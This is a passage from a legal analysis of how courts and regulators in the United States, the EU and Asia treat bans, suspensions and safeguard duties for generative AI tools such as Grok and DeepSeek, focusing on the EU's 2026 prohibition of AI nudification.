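The government also argued that China could secretly change what Americans saw on TikTok. This is much closer to a concern about content, and the court did not rely on it. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral, but he thought it would pass even strict scrutiny. The court also stressed that its ruling was narrow and depended on TikTok's size, its Chinese control and the amount of sensitive data it held.

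This reasoning could well support a federal law against a Chinese chatbot such as DeepSeek. People tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages, and the company's servers receive all of it. But Congress would probably need to pass a new law. The TikTok law lets the president add other foreign-controlled apps only if users can see content made by other users, and most chatbot conversations are private.

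The data argument applies only to the app, not to the open-weight model that people can run at home, so a ban on the model would need another reason. If lawmakers banned the model because its answers repeat Chinese propaganda, the law would be content-based and would probably face strict scrutiny.

*TikTok* offers much less support for banning an American chatbot. No foreign government controls ChatGPT or Grok, so a forced sale would serve no purpose, and courts would have less reason to defer to Congress on national security. If the government were worried about the data OpenAI collects, it could regulate that data directly. A ban prompted by what Grok produces would be based on content.

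A ban by an individual state would be even harder to defend. In *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), a federal judge blocked Montana's ban on TikTok and held that it probably failed even intermediate scrutiny. He thought Montana could have protected its residents' data with a privacy law, and that foreign policy was not a matter for the state. In 2020, a judge in California stopped the federal government from banning the Chinese messaging app WeChat, because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for it and there was little evidence of a threat. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling does not mean that a government can ban an app just by citing concerns about China.

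### How the results compare with Europe's

American and European courts would often, but not always, reach the same result through different reasoning. This is an estimate, because no top American or European court has ruled on a generative AI ban.

| Measure | American courts | European courts |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban on a domestic chatbot because some users make sexual deepfakes | Probably fails, because the provider could disable one function | Probably fails for the same reason, but a short suspension has a better chance |
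| National ban on a foreign-controlled chatbot over data, unless the owner sells it | Could pass intermediate scrutiny if the evidence is as strong as it was against TikTok | Could fail if data protection orders would work equally well |
| Ban on tools that make realistic nudes of real people, with no exception for consent | Uncertain, and may depend on how much lawful material it catches | More likely to pass, but the state would have to explain the missing exception |
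| Broad ban on deceptive election deepfakes | Probably fails strict scrutiny | Could pass if it is precise and leaves room for satire |

The European and American systems agree most about outright bans and differ more about sexual deepfakes. A European court would weigh the rights of the woman in the picture against those of the user who wants to make it, because the state must respect both. The EU's nudification rule allows for consent, which makes that comparison easier. In the United States, preventing her suffering counts as a government interest, but she generally has no constitutional right to protection from other private people. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had failed to remove a boy from his father, who then beat him, causing permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the state had not violated the boy's constitutional rights.

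American courts also distrust open-ended balancing. In *Stevens* the government proposed to decide which speech the First Amendment protects by weighing its value against the harm it does to society. The Supreme Court called this "startling and dangerous". Refusing to weigh speech this way protects unpopular speech from judges who see little value in it, but it can make a narrow law against a serious harm harder to defend than it would be before the European Court of Human Rights.

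American law usually protects speech more than European law does, but the reverse can be true for a content-neutral ban. If a milder measure would protect users' data just as well, the ban fails Europe's necessity test, whereas under intermediate scrutiny the American government may still, within limits, choose the stricter measure. The difference may be smaller in practice because European judges also defer on security, as they did in the RT France case. Even so, a government might find it easier to ban a foreign chatbot in the United States than in the European Union.

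## Prohibiting one harmful use instead of the whole tool

In 2026 the EU, like Minnesota, banned nudification and left the rest of generative AI lawful. But the EU's rule exempts images made with consent and general image tools whose providers have taken adequate precautions. These exemptions make the rule easier to defend in court than Minnesota's law but harder to enforce, because an authority may have to find out whether a woman agreed to a picture or whether a company's filter was good enough.

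The rule is part of the AI Act, which sorts AI systems largely by use. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. The Act classes systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, marking exams, policing and border control as "high-risk". Providers may sell these systems but must meet strict duties on matters such as data quality and documentation. Those duties start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Most generative AI tools are in neither group. Their providers must follow some transparency rules but don't need a licence to launch a chatbot.

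The same chatbot can fall into different categories depending on its use. An employer who uses it to write a job advert has few duties under the Act. Using it to rank applicants makes it a high-risk system, and using it to read emotions from employees' faces would normally break Article 5.

The original Article 5 list took effect on 2 February 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). It forbids AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, exploits their age, disability or poverty, or gives them a social score that leads to unfair treatment. It also forbids predicting crimes purely from someone's personality or profile, and inferring race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as a face. BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act* notes that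 companies may not collect facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only in a few serious cases.

### How nudification joined the list

On 11 March 2026 the European Commission confirmed in a letter to a member of the European Parliament that EU law did not ban AI systems that can make fake nudes or sexual images of children, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

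Spain had proposed a ban in January because of the Grok images, according to the Spanish government in La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Commission had already proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it, and France and Spain wanted to add the ban to that reform. Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole reform unless it included the ban.

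The Council of the EU and the European Parliament drafted the ban differently. Parliament's version covered realistic sexual images and videos of identifiable people who had not consented. It exempted systems with effective safety measures, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*. The Council's version also covered child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* described this version as a ban on models "likely to generate" such content.

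The final text combines the two. It covers both kinds of material and adds audio. It keeps an exemption for safeguards, but they must be "reasonable and adequate" instead of effective. The negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May. Parliament approved the reform on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

Without Parliament's exemption for tools with safeguards, a ban based on ability alone would have covered most good image generators, because a model that can draw a realistic human body for an anatomy lesson can usually also draw a naked picture of a real person. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing such technical capabilities. The exemption was also politically easy. According to Soares's *EU Lawmakers Move to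 Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (2026), Markéta Gregorová, one of Parliament's negotiators, said that most providers already had safeguards and would face minimal costs.

### What the rule covers

Article 5(1)(ba) forbids placing on the EU market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts without that person's consent. It also covers material that shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activities.

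The preamble lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. This is narrower than Minnesota's definition, which includes the inner thigh. It generally leaves out pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, which researchers included when they counted Grok's sexualised images. The EU adopted the rule because of Grok, but it does not cover some of the pictures that caused the outcry. The AI pictures Soares mentions of Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, in lingerie may well fall outside it too. The person in such a picture can still rely on data protection law or on national law about the use of her image.

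"Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, even if the scene around them is absurd. The prohibition covers a lifelike nude of a minister riding a dragon, but not a cartoon of him naked. It has no exception for satire, so a satirist has to depict the minister unrealistically, show him clothed or get his permission. That limits satire only slightly, and most courts would probably accept it.

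A person is identifiable if others can recognise her from her face, name, location, online username or another distinguishing feature. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's rights advocate, told Soares that this definition makes it harder for victims to get protection. A woman may know that a picture shows her even if nobody else can tell.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the particular picture or edit. For example, a model who agreed to pose nude for a photographer has not consented to more nudes of her being made with an AI tool.

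Article 5(1)(bb) applies the same prohibition to child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. The ban applies regardless of consent and even if the child is not identifiable. According to the preamble, it also covers wholly synthetic material. The only exception is for people who have a defence under national law because they are acting lawfully. The preamble gives the examples of police investigating a crime and testers checking whether an AI system complies with the ban. Without this exception, a company could hardly test whether its own filter worked.

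Article 5(1b) exempts edits that neither expose more of someone's intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity shown. Brightening a nude photograph or changing its background is therefore not "manipulation", even if the person shown did not agree to the edit. This exception applies only to the rule in point (ba) on adults' intimate images.

A court would probably not let the maker of a face-swapping tool use the exception. The maker might argue that putting a colleague's face on an actress in a pornographic film makes the film no more explicit than before, but the tool has generated new material that appears to show the colleague having sex.

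### When a provider or a user breaks it

Article 5(1a) limits the prohibition. A provider violates it by offering a system intended to make the forbidden material. A provider also violates it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Several conditions protect providers from liability for rare failures. The result must be reproducible, so a single strange picture that nobody can repeat does not count. The user must also be able to get the picture without significant technical modification of the system. Even if the outcome is foreseeable, the provider complies if its safeguards reliably prevent it and correct any misuse that the provider notices or hears about. A company that launches with a good filter but ignores complaints could still break the rule.

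The preamble gives examples of safeguards, including:

- removing harmful pictures from the training data
- training the model to refuse
- filtering both requests and results
- restricting how people may use the tool
- detecting abuse and acting on complaints

A provider doesn't necessarily need all of these safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. In practice, a provider therefore needs test results.

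The rule is narrower for deployers, the people or bodies that use an AI system in a professional capacity. They break it only if they use the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that designs posters with a poorly protected image generator does not break the rule, even if the tool produces a nude by accident.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. That description seems too broad, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is probably not a deployer, though a regulator could argue that his use stops being purely personal once he sends the image to the whole school. Where the ban does not apply, the victim has to rely on criminal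 law, data protection law or a civil claim. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

### Four tools under the rule

If a company advertises an app that removes clothes from photographs, nudity is the app's intended purpose, even if the company's terms tell users to upload only pictures of themselves. An app for consenting adults could still be lawful, but under the preamble, its provider should have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person in the picture. A box that the user ticks on that person's behalf would not be enough.

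Suppose independent testers try 1,000 times to make a general image generator undress people, and its safeguards fail three times. The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate, but the generator is probably lawful if its main rivals do no better and the provider quickly blocks the three methods that worked. If the leading rivals block every attempt, the provider will find it harder to argue that its safeguards are state of the art.

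If the same generator has no safeguards and 800 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the outcome is clearly foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider may not offer the generator in the EU. The prohibition covers the whole system, including the functions people use to make birthday cards, so a targeted prohibition can temporarily have the effect of an outright ban. But the provider can fix this by adding safeguards or switching off photo editing, which may take only hours.

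The original developer of an open-weight model is probably not liable for a user's altered version if the user had to retrain the model on thousands of pornographic pictures, because that is a significant technical modification. The developer probably is liable if the user only had to delete a line from a settings file. Many cases will fall between these two. For example, users of open image models can download small add-on files that change what the model draws, and attach them in minutes without any special skill. Making such a file does take skill, and the regulation does not specify whether to count the effort of the person who made it or only that of the user who attached it.

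The developer also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The preamble allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable for the way the developer released the model. A user who publishes the altered model as an undressing app becomes a provider, and the app's purpose makes it unlawful. If he keeps the model for private use, the AI Act probably does not apply to him. The rule is therefore least effective against determined abusers, who are also the most likely to get around an outright ban.

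### How the legislators justified the interference

Recital 14 of the preamble states that although the prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression and information and with the freedom to conduct a business, they respect the essence of both rights, have a basis in law and are proportionate. The EU Charter sets these conditions. The recital does not go through the proportionality test in order, but its arguments fit the stages roughly as follows.

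| Stage | What the preamble offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A published regulation that defines the forbidden material | An exact standard for safeguards |
| Legitimate aim | The rights to dignity, integrity, private life and data protection, freedom from degrading treatment, equality and the rights of the child | Nothing important |
| Suitability | These tools allow abuse on a large scale | An estimate of how much abuse the ban will prevent |
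| Necessity | The ban covers only realistic material of identifiable people without their consent, and general tools need only reasonable safeguards | A comparison with milder measures, such as faster removal of images |
| Balancing | A statement that the ban is proportionate | An estimate of how many lawful images providers will block |

The limits in the necessity row apply mainly to adults' images, since consent and identifiability do not matter for material that shows children.

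The preamble's main argument is that the ban is narrow. That is a good answer to anyone who fears that the EU has banned image generators, but it doesn't show that an even milder measure would fail. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, addressed that gap when the ban took effect, saying in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing a picture after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Minnesota defends its law with the same convincing argument.

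The Court of Justice would decide for itself whether the prohibition is proportionate, even if legislators say it is, and would probably uphold it. Banning lifelike nudes of people made without their consent restricts very little legitimate expression, and such images can harm the people depicted for years. The restriction on economic freedom is even easier to defend. A provider of a general tool keeps its product and customers, and the company behind an undressing app loses only a business that depends on abusing people.

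A challenge to how an authority applies the rule is more likely to succeed. If a regulator ordered a popular image generator off the market because three attempts in 1,000 had succeeded, the provider could argue that the rule did not require the order or that the order was disproportionate.

### Are "reasonable and adequate" safeguards too vague?

Providers have no set standard for how effective their filters must be, although a mistake could lead to a fine of many millions. The text is also inconsistent, because Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while under the preamble it is enough that they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. Courts can use a preamble to interpret a law, but it cannot override the law's articles.

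The usual reply is that many laws rely on general standards, such as the duty of drivers to take reasonable care. An exact list of filters would also be out of date within months, because users keep finding new ways around them. The Court of Justice usually accepts general wording if a company can use expert advice to work out what the law requires.

But companies need that advice before the rule applies, and the Commission published only draft guidelines on 2 December, the day the ban took effect. It is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines will not bind the courts either. The Commission's guidance on the original Article 5 list left the final interpretation to the Court of Justice, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*. Until the final version appears, authorities should warn a provider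 that has made a serious effort to comply before fining it. The maker of an undressing app should not get a warning first, because it knows what the app is for without any guidelines.

### Over-cautious filters

Like Minnesota's law, the EU rule gives providers a reason to block too much, so they may refuse anything that resembles nudity. The preamble lists several lawful uses, including apps for trying on clothes, medical simulations, mammograms and artistic nudes that are not realistic, but the prohibition doesn't require providers to allow them.

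The rule also lacks the user protections that helped the EU's copyright directive survive Poland's legal challenge, such as a way to complain when a filter blocks a lawful upload.

In the legislators' defence, a blocked upload suppresses something a person has already made, whereas someone whose request is refused can still use another tool or draw the picture himself. Those alternatives are usually enough, but they would not be for a cancer charity if every mainstream tool refused to illustrate its breast examination leaflet, even though a drawing that shows no identifiable woman is lawful. The Commission could reduce the problem with little effort by listing such examples in its final guidelines and stating that providers need not block them.

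Other critics think the rule covers too little. Silvia Semenzin, who studies digital violence, told Soares about AI images that show Muslim women without their hijabs. The rule does not cover these images, though some women experience them as a serious violation. A broader definition of intimacy would protect these women better but make it much harder for providers to predict which pictures were forbidden. Semenzin also wants the person who made a picture to have to prove consent, so that the victim does not have to prove its absence. The preamble places the burden of proof on the maker only for systems whose purpose is to make intimate material.

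### Who enforces it

In June 2026 only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise AI systems on their markets, and most of those authorities were still waiting for national laws to give them powers. Sadia Berdaï, who works on AI at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that her office had the skills but could legally act only under the GDPR, in cases that involved personal data. She named Italy and Denmark as two of the few countries that had passed the necessary laws.

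The gap matters less for the best-known tools. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with some exceptions. It is also responsible for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Grok falls under the AI Office on both grounds, since xAI made the model and Grok is built into X, a very large online platform.

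However, many undressing apps are small products that run on somebody else's model. National authorities generally oversee them, so the rule may be hardest to enforce against the apps it most clearly forbids. According to the Commission, people and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court. But suing is slow and expensive for victims, and the maker of an undressing app may be anonymous or based outside Europe.

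### Fines and the first steps

A company that breaks the prohibition faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms. A large provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €700 million, but a small firm that earns €2 million a year from an undressing app could pay no more than €140,000.

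The lower limit protects honest start-ups from ruin, but it makes the fine a weak deterrent for a small firm with a very profitable app. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which would hurt such a firm far more. Prosecutors may also bring criminal charges, although the preamble restates the rule that member states may not punish anyone twice for the same offence.

The ban is only days old and has not yet led to a fine. On 2 December the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had assessed the risk that their services contribute to violence against women, and what they were doing to stop people, including children, from downloading illegal apps.

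The Commission made these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so they are not yet a test of the new prohibition. They are still a sensible start, because an authority may never find the person behind an undressing app but can easily contact Apple and Google. An app removed from their stores and search results will reach far fewer casual users, and removing it leaves every lawful image generator available.

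The rule will be harder to apply to a general tool with imperfect safeguards. Soares reported in June that Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes of famous women. To show that xAI has broken the rule, the AI Office would need pictures that expose intimate parts or show explicit sex, evidence that ordinary users can produce them repeatedly, and proof that xAI's safeguards are weaker than its competitors'.

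## Suspending a service until it adds safeguards

An authority may need months to show that a provider's safeguards are inadequate, and the tool can keep producing abusive images in the meantime. A suspension stops that harm while the provider fixes the problem.

A well-run suspension has seven steps:

1. The authority issues an urgent order. It needs evidence of serious harm that is still going on, and it should suspend only the harmful function if the provider can switch that off quickly.
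2. It sets conditions, in the order or within days. Each should address the harm and be specific enough to test, such as refusing to undress people in photographs.
3. The provider sends evidence that it has met the conditions, including the tests its safeguards failed. The authority should ask only for what it needs to judge this.
4. Someone independent of the provider tests the changes. A fixed deadline keeps a slow tester from prolonging the suspension.
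5. The authority restores the service. If the chatbot passes before the image editor does, the chatbot should come back first.
6. The provider reports complaints and failures for a set period, and the authority repeats its tests.
7. The authority may suspend the service again if the harm returns, but it should need new evidence and hear the provider again.

Checking that a safeguard works takes extensive testing. If a filter misses 5% of abusive requests, a tester who sends 20 random abusive requests has a 36% chance of seeing no failures. With 100 requests, the chance falls to 0.6%. The tester also has to try local languages and every way of reaching the tool.

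The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already contains a cautious version of this procedure. As a last resort, a national regulator can ask a court to restrict access to an online platform if an infringement is causing serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The people affected get at least two weeks to comment. The restriction lasts four weeks, and the court limits how often the regulator can extend it. The procedure protects users well, but it is too slow for an emergency like the one in January 2026.

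### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Malaysia's communications regulator, MCMC, first sent warning notices to X Corp on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January, according to Yusof (2026) in *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*. According to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, the existing safeguards relied largely on users reporting images that Grok had already made. On 11 January MCMC restricted access to Grok until X and xAI had effective safeguards for women and children. It also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings but did not specify what these would involve, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot*.

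Officials met X's representatives on 21 January, and MCMC lifted the restriction two days later. In a statement quoted in Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), MCMC said that X "has confirmed" that the required measures were in place, but did not mention any test of its own.

Indonesia had suspended Grok a day before Malaysia did but took longer to restore access. X Corp promised in writing to follow Indonesian law, particularly on content moderation and child protection, according to INP Polri's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp's Compliance Commitment* (2026). Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of supervising online services, calling the promise "the basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process". AFP reported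 that the ministry could suspend Grok again if it found violations.

The Philippines had the shortest block. Its technology minister, Henry Aguda, said that people were using AI for child pornography and the government could not wait, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*. The telecoms regulator, the NTC, then told internet providers to block Grok. Access returned on 21 January after the NTC and the cybercrime centre, the CICC, led a technical assessment, as Darang (2026) reported in *Philippines lifts ban on xAI's Grok after corrective actions*.

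| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 January | 11 January | 15 or 16 January (reports differ) |
| Restored | From 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
| Legal power | Probably Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which the ministry normally uses to block online services | Probably the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, the main law on online content | The government cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act |
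| Conditions | A written commitment to prevent misuse and obey Indonesian law | Effective safeguards for women and children | Removal of image manipulation and pornographic content |
| Who verified them | The ministry, which continued its evaluation after restoring access | X confirmed its own measures | Government agencies led by the CICC and NTC |

The Philippine order may have had a weak legal basis. GizGuide's *DICT lifts ban* (2026) reports that the government cited poor content regulation under the Cybercrime Prevention Act. But in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice* (2014), the Philippine Supreme Court struck down the section of that act that let the justice department block online material without a court order. The government would therefore have needed another law that authorized blocking. xAI negotiated instead of going to court, so no judge examined the question.

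### What xAI changed, and whether it worked

On 8 January, X limited Grok's public image feature to paying users. On 14 January, it said the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. It also promised to stop users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal.

xAI went further in the Philippines. The CICC said the company had promised that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026).

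The available evidence suggests that these changes did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images of people on request, even when users said the people had not consented. Soares had reported much the same in June. No independent test seems to have shown that the safeguards were reliable. None of the three governments appears to have published test results, and the Philippine assessment can have taken only a few days.

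It is also hard to tell how much the blocks achieved. X announced its main worldwide change a few days after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, but European regulators were also pressing X at the time. The Philippines blocked Grok only after that announcement, so its order cannot have caused the change, although it may have secured the additional promises. British users got the worldwide safeguards without losing Grok, but they may have benefited from the pressure of the blocks in Asia.

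### Regulators that investigated without blocking

Four European authorities opened investigations into Grok and left it running. The table shows the maximum fines. Where it gives two figures, the higher one applies.

| Authority and law | Opened in 2026 | Maximum fine | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, DSA | 26 January | 6% of worldwide turnover | Still investigating |
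| Ofcom, Britain's Online Safety Act | 12 January | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | Narrower investigation, no final decision |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission, GDPR | 16 February | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Apparently still open |
| Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK GDPR | 3 February | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Apparently still open |

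The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks that Grok created. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X should have done this before the scandal. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that in one of them X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She questions whether the EU needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the ones it has. Her question is fair, because a proper assessment might have led X to add safeguards before anyone considered a block.

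But enforcement under the DSA is slow. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, including deceptive blue checkmarks, after a two-year investigation. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support. The Commission took from April 2024 until December 2026 to reach even preliminary findings in a case against Meta over scam advertisements (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). In urgent cases, however, the DSA allows the Commission to order interim measures to protect people before it reaches a final decision.

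Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. By 15 January X had told Ofcom about the new restrictions on the Grok account. Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but kept investigating what had gone wrong.

In October Ofcom dropped the questions about children's access to pornography for the time being. It had found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography without proving their age, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The case now concerns X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom must issue provisional findings and let X reply before it can decide that X broke the law.

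Ofcom needs a court order to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw. It can ask for one only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, and the court must find the order proportionate. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it was unlikely to seek blocks routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

The law also had a large gap, because it covered images that people shared on X but did not let Ofcom investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Ofcom might therefore have protected a British victim less if a picture came from the app than if the same picture came from Grok's public account on X.

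In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety argues that blocking orders are too slow (Griffiths, 2026). Even an interim order requires almost as much evidence as a full one. He suggests that Parliament could let Ofcom require a provider to take temporary action in urgent cases, with appropriate limits. If Ofcom used such a power to switch off photo editing, people could still use the chatbot. This would be a better emergency measure than a full block, provided a court could review it within days.

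Fines alone may not persuade smaller firms to comply. According to Griffiths, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers, but only two had paid, for a combined £135,000. Most of the firms were small and based abroad. He expects large companies to be more likely to pay, so unpaid fines are a better argument for blocking an anonymous undressing app than for blocking Grok.

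The two data protection authorities are asking whether the companies had a legal basis for using people's pictures and built in adequate protection. The Data Protection Commission (2026) is also examining whether X assessed the risks beforehand, as the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data. The ICO (2026) is investigating both X and xAI, including the design of Grok's safeguards. Both authorities can order a company to stop processing data, and the Irish regulator has secured a narrower halt that let users keep X's Grok Bot agent. In November it asked X to stop training AI on information the agent gathered about other people, and X paused that use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

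A regulator can also agree on monitoring with a company when a product launches. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta committed to a voluntary scheme for monitoring its new AI agent and reporting to the regulator. Such a scheme lets users keep access to the service, but the ICO would need to use its formal powers if Meta stopped cooperating.

### DeepSeek in 2025

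The restrictions on DeepSeek show how much a suspension depends on the company's cooperation. In January 2025 Italy's Garante asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately. In 2023 OpenAI had restored ChatGPT in Italy within a month by accepting the Garante's conditions, but an authority can hardly negotiate conditions with a company that denies the law applies to it.

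DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea, where the halt to new downloads lasted from 15 February to 28 April 2025. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent personal data abroad without users' consent and had passed the text they typed to a Beijing company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped passing on the text, issued a Korean privacy policy and gave users more control over their data. The regulator published its findings a few days before downloads resumed, so the public could compare the problems with the changes. Existing users kept their access during the halt, so some continued to send data to DeepSeek while the regulator investigated.

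In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop its unlawful transfers of users' data to China or withdraw its app from German stores. When DeepSeek did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content under the DSA, which obliged them to review her report but not to remove the app. This was milder than a national block, but it left a decision about a legal dispute to two private companies.

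### Objections to suspensions

The most obvious objection is that lawful users lose the service too. Indonesians could not use Grok for 22 days. Regulators answer that the blocks were urgent and temporary. The CICC described the Philippine block as a preventive measure during legal and technical reviews, and Malaysia could point out that its warnings had failed.

There is a good case for suspending a whole service for the first few days. Internet providers can usually block a site but can't switch off one function inside it, so a government may have no narrower measure if the company refuses to help. The case became weaker once X showed on 14 January that it could restrict image editing separately. Indonesia could then have offered to restore the text chatbot while it checked the image tools.

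Another objection is that officials and companies negotiate the terms in private. Sabar answered that the ministry would continue to evaluate Grok after restoring access, but this addresses the objection only if others can check the evaluation. If X's commitment remains private, the public cannot tell whether officials later suspend Grok because X broke its promise or because they disliked one of Grok's political answers.

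Investigations are also partly secret. Ofcom says this is because it must follow strict rules on sharing information and give X a fair process. That reason is more convincing because Ofcom must set out its evidence to X before it can find a breach. A regulator that suspends a service could publish the commitments and test results, leaving out only trade secrets and details that would help people get around the filters.

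The threat of another block can also lead a company to remove lawful content. xAI promised the Philippines the "total exclusion of pornographic content", according to Newswav's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes*. That wording could cover a drawing of fictional adults as well as a fake nude of a real woman. Taken literally, a promise to end all "content manipulation" would also rule out repairing a scratched family photograph.

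Regulators answer that they will act only if the company breaks the rules. Indonesia tied any further suspension to violations, and the CICC said it would monitor compliance. But as with Minnesota's law and the EU's nudification rule, a company is safer if it blocks too much, and here a mistake could shut it out of a whole national market. To reduce the pressure to overblock, regulators should state in writing which uses remain lawful, and testers should count how many harmless requests the new safeguards refuse.

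## Placing duties on providers and limits on certain users

The governments that suspended Grok acted after it had produced the images. Lawmakers can also set duties that apply to providers from the day they launch a tool, restrict who may use it and where, and make people liable for the harm they cause with it. These measures leave the tool available to most of the public, so they are usually easier to justify than a ban. But each prevents different harms. A label on a fake video can warn voters that a politician never gave the speech it shows, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude of her.

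### Marking AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate in a format that software can read. Anyone with a suitable detector could then check whether a photograph of a burning hospital came from an image generator. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. A large company that ignores the duty risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

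The text Jarovsky quotes exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. It also exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. A letter therefore needs no mark if a program only corrected its spelling, but it does if the program wrote it from rough notes.

Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly, with lighter rules for art and satire. They must also label some published text, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

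A provider can mark a picture in two main ways. It can attach a record to the file showing that an AI system made the picture, but the record is lost when someone takes a screenshot. It can also hide a watermark by changing the pixels slightly, which survives a screenshot but may not survive heavy editing. For text, a model can favour certain words in a pattern that software recognises, but a few sentences are usually too short to show the pattern, and rewriting the text removes it.

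Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements for marks, which must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The EU's code of practice on marking therefore calls for providers to combine several techniques and offer people a way to check for the marks. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it may expect closer scrutiny, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*.

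Even a good system for marking AI output has a large gap, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home can often switch the watermark off. The lack of a mark therefore doesn't prove that a picture is real. Garina reports that detectors that judge by content alone aren't yet reliable enough to fill this gap. If a detector wrongly flags one in 100 essays that pupils wrote themselves, a school that checks 5,000 such essays will falsely accuse 50 pupils.

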